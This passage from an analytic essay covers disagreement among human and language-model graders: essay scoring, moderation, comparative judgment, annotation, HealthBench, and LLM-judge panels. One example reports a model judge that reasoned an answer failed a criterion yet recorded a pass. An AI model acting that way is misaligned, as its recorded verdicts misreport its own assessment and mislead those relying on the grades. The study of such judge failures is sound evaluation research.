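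Smith then changed the procedure so that readers made decisions only about the course they had taught most recently. A teacher who had just taught English A could decide whether a student belonged in English A, but not whether the student belonged in B or C. The teacher now answered a practical question about placement instead of judging how good the essay was. Months of teaching the course had prepared her to answer it, because she had seen what her students could do when they arrived and how they fared afterward.

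Washington State University simplified the question further. Its first readers decided only whether a student obviously belonged in the regular first-year course, and more experienced staff dealt with everyone else. Richard Haswell, who helped design the system, explained it with a theory of categories. In holistic scoring, each score level is supposed to have a clear boundary, but a teacher who recognises a typical first-year student compares the essay with a prototype and doesn't need to know exactly where the category ends.

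Smith avoided the word "validity" and asked instead whether placements were "adequate", which he judged mainly by classroom teachers' views and final course grades. These are better evidence than agreement alone, but neither is fully independent of the placement. A teacher may accept a student as suitable partly because colleagues placed her there, and a good grade in an easy course doesn't show that she would have failed a harder one. *Wrestling with Positivism* adds that common sense can also be used to argue against relying on the people closest to a decision, who may be least able to make it wisely because they have a stake in it.

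### Teacher panels in Queensland

Queensland relied on teachers' judgments on a much larger scale. *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* (Matters, Pitman and O'Brien, 1998) describes the state's senior secondary system in the 1990s, which had no external examinations in individual subjects. Schools set their own assessments and proposed one of five levels of achievement for each student, from very limited to very high. Panels of teachers from across the state then reviewed folios of student work to check that schools applied similar standards, a process called moderation.

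The teachers did use criteria. In geography, for example, the syllabus described five standards on each of four criteria, including research and communication. To reach a given level overall, a student generally needed that standard on most criteria and could not be more than one standard below it on any, so teachers were not simply adding up points. Sadler says experts often want to prevent a very high score on one criterion from making up for a very low score on another, and such a rule does this. Teachers also considered how a student's work had developed over the course, using knowledge of the tasks that an outside examiner would lack.

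In 1994, Masters and McBryde had two markers independently rate each of 546 folios on a 50-point scale. Markers received the folios in one of three arrangements: grouped by school with the school's own assessment criteria, grouped by school without them, or in random order without them. Inter-rater reliability was very high, at 0.94, in all three. Seeing a school's criteria therefore made no measurable difference, perhaps because the markers already shared the standards in the syllabus.

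Queensland's results were far better than Vermont's first results, although graders in both places judged varied classroom work. Queensland's markers judged a whole subject folio on one scale, and teachers there were used to comparing such work, whereas Vermont's graders were new to portfolio scoring and gave many separate scores. Queensland's students also ranged across all five levels, which raises reliability. Matters and colleagues worked for the board that ran the Queensland system, so they had an interest in its reputation, but the figures they report come from a separate evaluation.

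They defend the system partly with Moss's ideas, since teachers interpreted each folio in context. Yet the best evidence that it worked came from conventional independent ratings. This combination is close to what Mislevy asked for, because teachers could use judgment that no formula would reproduce, and outsiders could still check whether other teachers would have judged the same way.

### Comparative judgment

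Comparative judgment dispenses with grades as well as detailed criteria. A judge looks at two essays and says which is better. Many judges make many such choices, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in the 1920s. Modern versions usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each essay $i$ a value $\theta_i$ and assumes that

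$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two essays with the same value each have a 50% chance of winning. If one essay's value is 1.1 higher, it should win 75% of the time, and if it is 2.2 higher, 90% of the time. Software finds the values that make the judges' choices most probable.

A judge's harshness doesn't distort the results of this method, because she must still prefer one of the two essays. The 20-point difference in generosity between Edgeworth's examiners would have disappeared. Judges also don't have to remember what a 4 looks like, which removes one cause of drift over a long day. But they must make many decisions, 8,000 if each of 1,000 essays appears in 16 comparisons. The Western Australian researchers used the method only on a small scale, to check their new rubric.

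The model places all essays on a single line, which can hide differences in what judges value. Suppose one essay is original but untidy, another is tidy but dull, and 70% of judges prefer the original one. The model then places the original essay 0.85 higher. If only 30% of the panel preferred it, the order would reverse. Because no criterion has an official weight, the choice of judges determines the weights. As with averaged scores, more comparisons do not remove a bias that all the judges share.

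### The dispute over adaptive pairing

We learn very little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one, because the result is obvious. In adaptive comparative judgment, the software therefore starts to pair essays with similar estimated values after a few rounds. Alastair Pollitt, who developed this version, reported reliabilities above 0.9, which would be exceptional for essays.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment argued that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient. He showed in simulations that the coefficient could be high even when judges chose at random. The coefficient compares the spread of the estimated values with their estimated error, and adaptive pairing can preserve a spread that arose by chance.

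For example, suppose that judges are guessing and each essay has had four comparisons. Some essays will have won three of the four by luck. If their opponents were all in an unlucky group that won one in four, the model puts the groups 1.1 apart. The software then pairs lucky essays with each other and unlucky essays with each other. After 12 more comparisons per essay, the gap is still 1.1, because no judge has compared the two groups again. But the estimated error has fallen, since each essay now has 16 comparisons. If the software had instead kept pairing lucky essays with unlucky ones, and each had won half of the next 12, the lucky essays would each have won nine of 16 and the gap would have shrunk to 0.25.

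Defenders of adaptive pairing accept that it can inflate reliability but consider the inflation small in realistic conditions, where judges are not guessing and the early rounds provide enough information before adaptation begins. The size of the inflation therefore depends on the design, and a coefficient of 0.9 from an adaptive exercise is not comparable with 0.9 from independent double marking. A safer check is to divide the judges into two groups, have each group judge all the essays separately, and correlate the two scales. If everyone is guessing, that correlation will be close to zero on average.

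### What each system does with disagreement

All these systems rely on expert judgment, but they handle disagreement between experts differently. Comparative judgment lets judges keep their different values and averages their decisions into a scale that reflects the balance of opinion on the panel. This works well if the differences are accidental, but if they come from two schools of thought, the ranking may be one that neither school would defend.

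Pittsburgh and Queensland reduced disagreement before scoring began, by choosing readers who had taught the same course or worked with the same standards. Such readers may agree because experience has taught them what matters, or because they have picked up the same prejudices from one another, and a reliability of 0.94 is compatible with either explanation. Pittsburgh had some protection against shared prejudices because its readers saw how earlier students fared in their courses, whereas graders who train on anchor papers learn only whether they matched the official score.

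Universities often accept disagreement between graders in ordinary coursework. One academic grades the work, and Sadler notes that academics may defend their differing standards as a right. A student who takes thirty courses will meet both harsh and generous graders, so much of the difference averages out over a degree, but not for a student whose scholarship or licence depends on one piece of work. Washington State's arrangement is more careful with such cases because a first reader who is unsure of a score can pass the essay to someone with more experience.

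## Whether disagreement between graders is error or information

We need to know what caused a disagreement between graders before deciding whether to remove it or keep a record of it. Passing a doubtful essay to a more experienced grader helps if the first grader lacked experience, but if the two graders want different things from an essay, it replaces one set of values with another.

### Four causes and their remedies

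Two teachers may give the same essay a 5 and a 3 because of carelessness, or because they differ in severity or values. The essay may also be ambiguous, for example if it ends with a remark that one teacher takes as irony and the other as a blunder. The criterion can be ambiguous too, as when it includes "insight" without specifying whether the insight has to be the student's own.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | Remedy |
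|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A grader disagrees with her own earlier score | Shorter sessions, second readings, averaging |
| Differing severity | One grader scores lower on nearly everything | Anchor papers, or a correction to her marks |
| Differing values | The gap depends on the kind of work, and recurs | Decide whose values count, or report the views separately |
| Ambiguity in the work or criterion | Many graders split over the same pieces, and may waver themselves | Rewrite the criterion or obtain the missing information |

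Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a similar breakdown for people who label data for machine learning. In a simplified form, the score that grader $i$ gives to work $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$X_{ijt} = \mu_j + \rho_i + \delta_{ij} + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the view of the work that graders share, $\rho_i$ is the grader's general severity, $\delta_{ij}$ is her own settled view of this particular work, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of tiredness or distraction that day. Correcting for severity removes $\rho$. Having the same grader reread the work and averaging her scores reduces only $\sigma$. Adding graders reduces all three, but averaging $\delta$ combines different points of view, much as a vote would.

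This version has no separate term for ambiguity. Ambiguity increases $\delta$ if graders settle on different readings, and $\sigma$ if each grader wavers between readings. The full model has a separate term for item difficulty, because a hard item can also mislead all graders in the same direction without causing disagreement.

Real disputes often mix these causes. *Validating academic assessment* (Graaff, Reed and Shay, 2004) describes a university department puzzled that three markers had given different marks to the same postgraduate research reports. The markers' comments showed that they shared criteria but weighted them differently. One criterion, the writer's "voice", also had four possible meanings, a problem a department can solve by choosing one. But the markers also disagreed about how much the students' use of language should count. This was a question of values, and they never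 settled it, even after writing common descriptions of the criteria. Graaff and colleagues warn that such discussions can harden a disagreement as easily as resolve it.

### Fifty-three readers and five schools of thought

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, the ETS study behind the standard writing rubric, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) tried to find out why readers disagree. They gave their 53 readers no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people grade when nobody controls them. The readers came from six fields: college English teaching, social science, natural science, writing and editing, law, and business.

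Of the 300 student papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. This follows from the median correlation of 0.31 between readers, though it sounds worse. In a group of 53 readers, somebody will nearly always be far from the average. Even readers who correlated at 0.8 would give a typical paper about five different grades if grades had a standard deviation of 2.

Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was random or came from preferences peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected substantial agreement about the papers' general merit, along with five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. A typical correlation of 0.31 between readers means that general agreement accounts for roughly 31% of the variance in one reader's grades. Since random and idiosyncratic variation accounts for over half,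 less than a fifth is left for the schools.

The standard rubric's five headings, from ideas to wording, came from these schools. A rubric that lists all five with fixed weights combines five rival views of good writing into one. Every grader who follows it has to give spelling the same weight, including those who had thought it hardly mattered.

The schools did not match the readers' professions exactly. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, perhaps because English teachers grade more papers and so make fewer random errors. There is also some doubt about whether such groupings are real. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance, though they had only 20 readers and 38 essays, far less data than the 1961 study.

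This study offers plenty of support for standardizing graders. A college applicant's score should not depend on which of the 53 readers gets her paper, and most of the difference between readers was noise or personal taste. The readers also shared a common ranking to some extent. The typical correlation between two readers was 0.31, so by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 53 has a reliability of 0.96. Diederich and colleagues themselves called the study "a stepping stone toward closer agreement".

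In *To Tell the Truth*, Broad argues from the same figures that the researchers missed a chance to map what educated people value in student writing. They found the disagreement "disturbing", he says, and moved quickly to simplify it. He quotes their statement that competent readers "will genuinely differ in tastes and standards". A student who learns that some readers will forgive her spelling for the sake of her ideas, and that others won't, knows something she couldn't learn from an average grade of 5.

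Broad's argument covers less of the data than he implies. It applies to the schools of thought and perhaps to some individual preferences, but not to random error, which nobody benefits from preserving. The study put random error and individual preferences into one category, so its headline figure doesn't show how much of the variation was worth keeping. To separate the two, the readers would have had to grade some papers twice.

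Diederich may have been closer to Broad than the later history of rubrics suggests. In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell (2014), who had once criticised the 1961 study as reductive, reviews a collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers. He argues that Diederich meant his later grading scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, not to assign each paper a single score. Diederich had also drafted a 97-item profile for recording pupils' development.

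### Physicians' disputes in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. Part of it records physicians' yes-or-no judgments of whether a model's answer met a given criterion, on matters such as referring emergencies or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a pairing of one answer with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

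The researchers then split the variance in the judgments and found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% explained by neither. Differences in severity between physicians were therefore a minor problem, as they had been between Edgeworth's examiners. Removing the votes of seven physicians with outlying records lowered the rate of disputes by only 0.06 of a percentage point.

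Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to each case, but their model has no term for the case itself. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not. Even if every physician agreed that the first answer meets the criterion on emergencies and the second fails it, the model would put the difference between the two answers into the remainder, where it looks like disagreement.

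We can make a rough estimate of how much this matters. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%, of cases, and the real physicians agreed on 77.5%. Agreement corrected for chance, calculated like Cohen's kappa, is then

$$\frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

If the physicians are interchangeable, this 36% is also roughly the share of the variance that two of them have in common when they judge the same case. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 percentage points, so about 20 come from real differences between answers. On this estimate, a quarter of the 81.8% is not disagreement. About 60 points of disagreement remain, which is still a lot.

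Little that the researchers measured could explain why graders disagreed. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often graders disagreed, and evaluative wording in the criteria made only a small difference. A statistical model that used features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could remove, for example because context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, or only genuine medical uncertainty.

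| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 0.39 for prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and 0.15 for prompts without uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer was right to call the evidence unsettled. But if the prompt leaves out the patient's age, each physician may imagine a different patient.

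This suggests that an examiner should add any missing context to the question before retraining the graders. But the tags explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disputes, and the comparison is between different prompts, since nobody added the missing information and asked physicians to judge the answers again. Prompts with missing context may also have had different criteria, such as whether the model asked for more details, and those criteria produced more disputes than any other kind.

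*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions. The difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. A rule about whether an implied warning counts would probably raise agreement. But a rule that accepted only explicit warnings would also favour answers that spell everything out, whether or not the patient needed it.

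The HealthBench data are also limited because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians split, we can't tell which of them holds the unusual view, or whether either does. Two physicians chosen at random will split 18% of the time over an answer that 90% of physicians would accept, and 50% of the time over one that divides the profession evenly. A single split is therefore not enough to establish that the profession is divided.

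### The case for keeping every label

People who build machine learning datasets usually ask several annotators to label each item and keep the majority's answer as the "gold" label, so a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a vote of 99 to 1. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away information. Plank calls plausible differences between annotators "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one of them can be right. On this view, dataset makers should publish every annotator's labels, and researchers should compare a model's output with the whole distribution. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, make a similar case about how researchers evaluate models.

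*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) uses medical sentences to support the idea that disagreement can be information. All the annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus says that antibiotics treat typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat the disease, but it doesn't quite say so. The split vote reflects that ambiguity, which a majority label would hide.

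Aroyo and Welty also object to the usual remedy for disagreement, more detailed instructions. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as saying that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another on a label that most readers would reject. Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming the agreement scores". Their examples show that it can happen but not how often, and a different rule might have produced agreement on the right label.

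Keeping the distribution also requires many annotators. In their experiments, the pattern of votes became stable only with about 15 annotators per sentence. Most of HealthBench has two graders per case, which is too few to provide a distribution worth preserving.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, argue that the field is still in a "consensus trap" and treats disagreement as technical noise. But consensus is sometimes the goal. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes a distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one standard, and descriptive labelling, in which they report their own views. A licensing board needs graders to apply its standard, so it has good reason to discourage them from using their own. A researcher who wants to know which jokes people find offensive would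 lose that information by training annotators to give the same answer.

The board might still keep the individual scores. A candidate who passed by four votes to three and one who passed by seven to none would both get a licence, but the board would know which decision to review.

### Telling a minority reading from a mistake

Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Even Aroyo and Welty, who encourage disagreement, classify annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other annotator. That is a sensible way to identify people who click at random, but it would also classify the only expert in the group as low quality.

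To estimate how much disagreement is legitimate, someone has to decide which labels are errors. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets recording which of two model answers people prefer, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from informative disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators judged whether a statement followed from a short passage, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they judged all the justifications for each of the 500 items, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given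 it still accepted their own justification.

The annotators rejected about 11% of their own justifications, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that was an error by this test. Removing the justifications that their writers had rejected raised agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the justifications that most of the other annotators accepted instead raised it to 0.69, though filtering by other people's approval is almost certain to raise agreement. Even then, items still had an average of 1.28 different labels. The items came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary items would probably show less variation.

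One item shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a defensible reading. The passage said that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement said that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the passage mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later rejected the argument, but two of the other three accepted it. The annotator was right to reject it, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. If the researchers had relied on the other annotators' approval, they would have classified a mistake as a defensible reading.

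Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments and found that certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's justifications more often than their general strictness would predict. Annotators who held different but coherent views would produce this pattern, but so would two annotators who used the same bad shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both the passage and the statement. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the pattern as evidence, but not proof, that there are several valid readings. There were only four annotators, so the pairs are few.

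Repeat grading is the simplest way to identify carelessness, and its results vary widely between tasks. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between pathologists on such biopsies may therefore come from individual inconsistency. In Vermont, by contrast, mathematics graders agreed with themselves much better than with one another. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the share of disagreement that comes from individual inconsistency is unknown there.

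A grader who gives the same score twice may be repeating a mistake, so her reasons matter. If she says that an essay has no conclusion, someone else can check. Facts may not settle a disagreement, as with the Connecticut readers who built different stories from the same portfolio, but they can rule out readings that depend on an oversight.

Later outcomes offer another test. Suppose two graders differ only because of random error, so that their scores are $T + E_1$ and $T + E_2$. The true score cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

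$$X_1 - X_2 = E_1 - E_2$$

If two graders disagree only because of random error, the difference between their scores should not correlate with anything else about the students, such as their grades in the next course. This holds even if one grader is harsher by a constant amount. If the difference does predict later grades, at least one grader is responding to something real in the essays that the other misses or weighs differently.

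A grader who differs from her colleague in a predictable way may be responding to something other than merit. She may, for example, mark down a regional dialect, and her scores may even predict later grades if the next teacher shares the prejudice. Outcomes are most useful for comparing graders when both are trying to predict the same thing, such as whether a student will cope with a particular writing course. If they disagree about whether originality matters more than organisation, they can't use later grades to determine who is right, and whoever is responsible for the assessment has to choose.

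## Whether greater agreement makes language-model graders more valid

Regrading a whole examination under a new rubric costs far less with LLM judges than with human graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a rubric that makes LLM judges agree more also brings them closer to human graders, paying about $240 for nearly 130,000 gradings by five judges. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

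### Rewriting the disputed clauses

Han and Kim started from the idea that judges disagree where a rubric is unclear. An editor model split each rubric into short clauses, and the five judges marked a sample of work as passing or failing each one. The editor then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, using the reasons they had given in the cases where they disagreed. It had no access to human scores. Finally, the judges graded new work with both the original and the edited rubrics.

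Almost any rewriting might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples, so Han and Kim made a second edited rubric as a control. The same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses, picked at random from those the first edit had left alone. With this control rubric, alpha on the news summaries was 0.572, about the same as with the original. The gain therefore came from choosing the disputed clauses. This isn't very surprising, since the control clauses had less disagreement to remove, but it does show that disagreement between judges can help locate unclear wording.

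Han and Kim repeated the experiment on medical conversations from HealthBench and on USR, a set of chatbot replies. They had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only the change on the news summaries met that standard. The table gives the changes from the original rubric to the edited one, with 95% intervals. Agreement with humans is on a different scale in each row.

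| Material | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement with physicians seems to have fallen on the medical conversations. Neither this fall nor the rise in alpha on the chatbot replies remained significant after Han and Kim corrected for having made nine main comparisons. With that many comparisons, at least one will often look significant by chance.

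The method may have had too little room to make a difference on these two datasets. The editor rewrote only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, covering 15% of the graded cases, and physicians often disagree about these answers. The chatbot dataset is small, and the judges already agreed fairly well on it.

### What "no detectable change" leaves open

For the news summaries, Han and Kim used Kendall's tau to measure the judges' agreement with experts. Tau compares how two graders order each pair of items. A tau of 0.50 means that, ignoring ties, the judges put about three pairs in the experts' order for every pair they reversed. Tau was 0.501 before the edits and 0.494 after.

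The interval around that difference runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a small gain. To show that nothing had changed, Han and Kim would have needed an equivalence test, which requires deciding beforehand how small a change is negligible and then showing that the whole interval lies within that margin. They ran no such test and warn readers about this.

If the edits had only removed random error, the correlation between the judges' average score and any other measure should have risen by less than 2%, or about 0.008 for a tau of 0.501. This estimate treats alpha as the reliability of a single judge. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the average of five judges a reliability of 0.87 before the edits and 0.90 after them, and correlations are proportional to the square root of reliability.

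The result makes a large improvement unlikely, but the experiment could not have detected the modest one that classical test theory predicts. Averaging five judges had already removed most of their random error, which left little for a clearer rubric to remove. Comparing single judges would be a more sensitive test, because the expected gain for a single judge was about 6%.

The comparison with the control rubric raises more doubt about the method. On all three datasets, agreement with humans was lower when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than when it rewrote the random ones. The differences were small (0.022, 0.007 and 0.012), and each interval included zero, though barely for the news summaries. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three differences would favour the control by chance one time in eight.

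Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor who clarifies an ambiguous clause has to choose a reading. Suppose judges use a rubric to rate whether a summary covers the "important" information. Some take this to mean the main event, and others include its causes. If the editor settles on the main event, all five judges will apply the same standard, but the experts may have cared about the causes. The judges' scores can't show which reading the experts intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among the judges to find unclear clauses, then consulting human scores or the annotators' original instructions to decide how to clarify those clauses.

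On the news summaries, the panel's agreement rose with the edited rubric, but two of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, contradicted their own earlier scores more often.

### Why a panel cannot average away a shared error

Averaging reduces only independent errors, and companies train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so different models may make the same mistakes. For example, in preliminary checks, Han and Kim tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that passes an answer only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku wrote that the answer failed the criterion's first step, but still recorded a pass.

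The earlier formula for committees whose members conform also covers panels of models. If each judge's error has a variance of $V$ and the errors of any two judges correlate at $\rho$, we can rearrange it to give the error variance of the average of $n$ judges as

$$V\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

The first term comes from error that the judges share, which averaging does not reduce, so only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With five judges and $\rho = 0.6$, the error variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68 times that of a single judge. This is about the same reduction as averaging one and a half independent judges would give. With a hundred judges, the error variance would still be 0.604 times that of a single judge.

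Shared error also makes the judges agree more. The table compares two panels. In both panels, quality and each judge's error have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One judge's correlation with quality | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Five-judge average's correlation with quality | 0.91 | 0.77 |
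| Limit for a very large panel | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The individual judges are equally good in both panels. The second panel is worse, but its members agree with each other more, so someone who chose between the panels by agreement would pick it.

### Consensus among models and consensus among people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for this pattern in real scores. Their data include 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer separately, and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored them too. Under one rubric, task quality, graders judged whether an answer met requirements they could check. The other two, on acceptable language and on hallucinations (made-up content), left more to the grader's judgment. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of graders.

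| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On acceptable language, two models agreed exactly as well as two people did, with a correlation of about 0.36. If models and people had been measuring the same thing with independent errors, a model's ratings should have correlated with a person's at about 0.36 too, but the correlation was 0.21. After correction for attenuation, what the models' ratings have in common correlates only about 0.58 with what the people's ratings have in common. The corresponding correlation is 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The models' agreement therefore partly reflected something that the human raters weren't scoring.

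Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the models' scores. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle gives an approximate correlation. Each figure in the next table is a correlation with the average of two human raters, and the last column gives the third rater's correlation with the same average. The column for a very large panel is an estimate, explained below.

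| Rubric | One model | Five models | Very large panel (estimate) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Averaging scores across models clearly helped. Two models were enough to match a single human rater on task quality, but five were not enough on the other two rubrics, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel, however large, would be enough.

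That conclusion is doubtful for hallucinations. They assumed that each extra judge brings a fixed fraction of the improvement that the one before it brought, but when errors are correlated, the gains shrink more slowly than that. If each model correlates at $r$ with the human average and at $q$ with the other models, the average of $n$ models correlates with the human average at

$$r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)q}}$$

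which approaches $r/\sqrt{q}$ as the panel grows. This is how the table's estimates arise. If further models resembled the first five, a panel of eight to ten would match one person on hallucinations, and a very large panel would come close on acceptable language.

The main finding holds after this correction. On both of these rubrics, a very large panel of people would correlate with the two-person average at about 0.73, far above the models' limits of 0.42 and 0.49. As a team adds more models, their average score will approach a consensus that differs from the human one.

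The gap was even wider in a second dataset of medical advice in three Indian languages. When the graders had to choose the better of two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between two models and 0.128 between a model and the human choices. But the dataset doesn't identify the individual human raters, so we can't tell how well people would have agreed with one another.

All these comparisons treat human scores as the standard, but human graders can share errors too. A model might lower a score for a false statement that all three raters missed, which would reduce its correlation with them.

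### Testing whether a judge notices what matters

Another way to test a judge is to edit the work and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it should change after an edit that does. They measure each condition with a probability:

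$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

$S$ measures invariance and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that passes everything without reading it has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and several such judges would always agree with one another. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1, so neither score is very informative alone.

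Most earlier research on LLM judges tested only invariance, for example by checking whether a verdict changes when an answer gets longer or appears in a different position. Chen and colleagues tested both invariance and sensitivity to relevant changes, in this case whether judges detect that a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The relevant edits either widened a claim's scope, for instance by changing "some" to "all" or extending a result to another population, or made the claim more confident, for instance by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

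A language model wrote the edits, but three people decided whether each one made the claim go beyond its evidence. A model labelling the edits might have had the same blind spots as the judges. After the human check, 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits remained.

Across seven judges, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The judges' decisions almost always stayed the same when they should have, but the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. $S$ was high partly because the researchers, to compare the judges fairly, chose cut-offs on the grading scale that kept it at 0.90 or above. The informative result is the low $R$ at those cut-offs.

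Judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time but a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. Their performance varied widely, from an $R$ of 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best judge, to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout, the worst. Consistent grading did not indicate sensitivity to these changes. When asked to grade the same item again, Haiku repeated its first grade only 41% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout did so 97% of the time.

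The seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. The test of invariance was also easier than the researchers had planned. They had included two kinds of edit that made a sentence longer, but dropped both because the human annotators disagreed too often about whether these edits changed the claim. One annotator often thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The figure of 0.945 therefore doesn't cover length bias, one of the best-known problems with LLM judges.

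### What combining judges might do to sensitivity

Chen and colleagues predict that combining several judges would raise $S$ and leave $R$ unchanged. They planned to test this but had not done so when they published, so their study does not show how combining judges affects the 0.319.

Their prediction rests on a proof that a judge can have any combination of $S$ and $R$. A high $S$ therefore guarantees nothing about $R$, but the proof doesn't establish how voting would change either number. Suppose that seven judges give the same verdict on the original sentence, and that each has a 31.9% chance of changing it after a relevant edit, independently of the others. A majority would then change its verdict only 15% of the time after a relevant edit, and almost never after an irrelevant one, so the panel would be steadier than any of its members but would also miss relevant edits more often.

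The result changes under other assumptions. If all seven judges detected the same edits, voting would leave $R$ at 0.319. If the panel averaged the judges' grades instead of counting votes, it might detect shifts too small to reach any judge's cut-off, and $R$ could rise.

### Examples and separate questions

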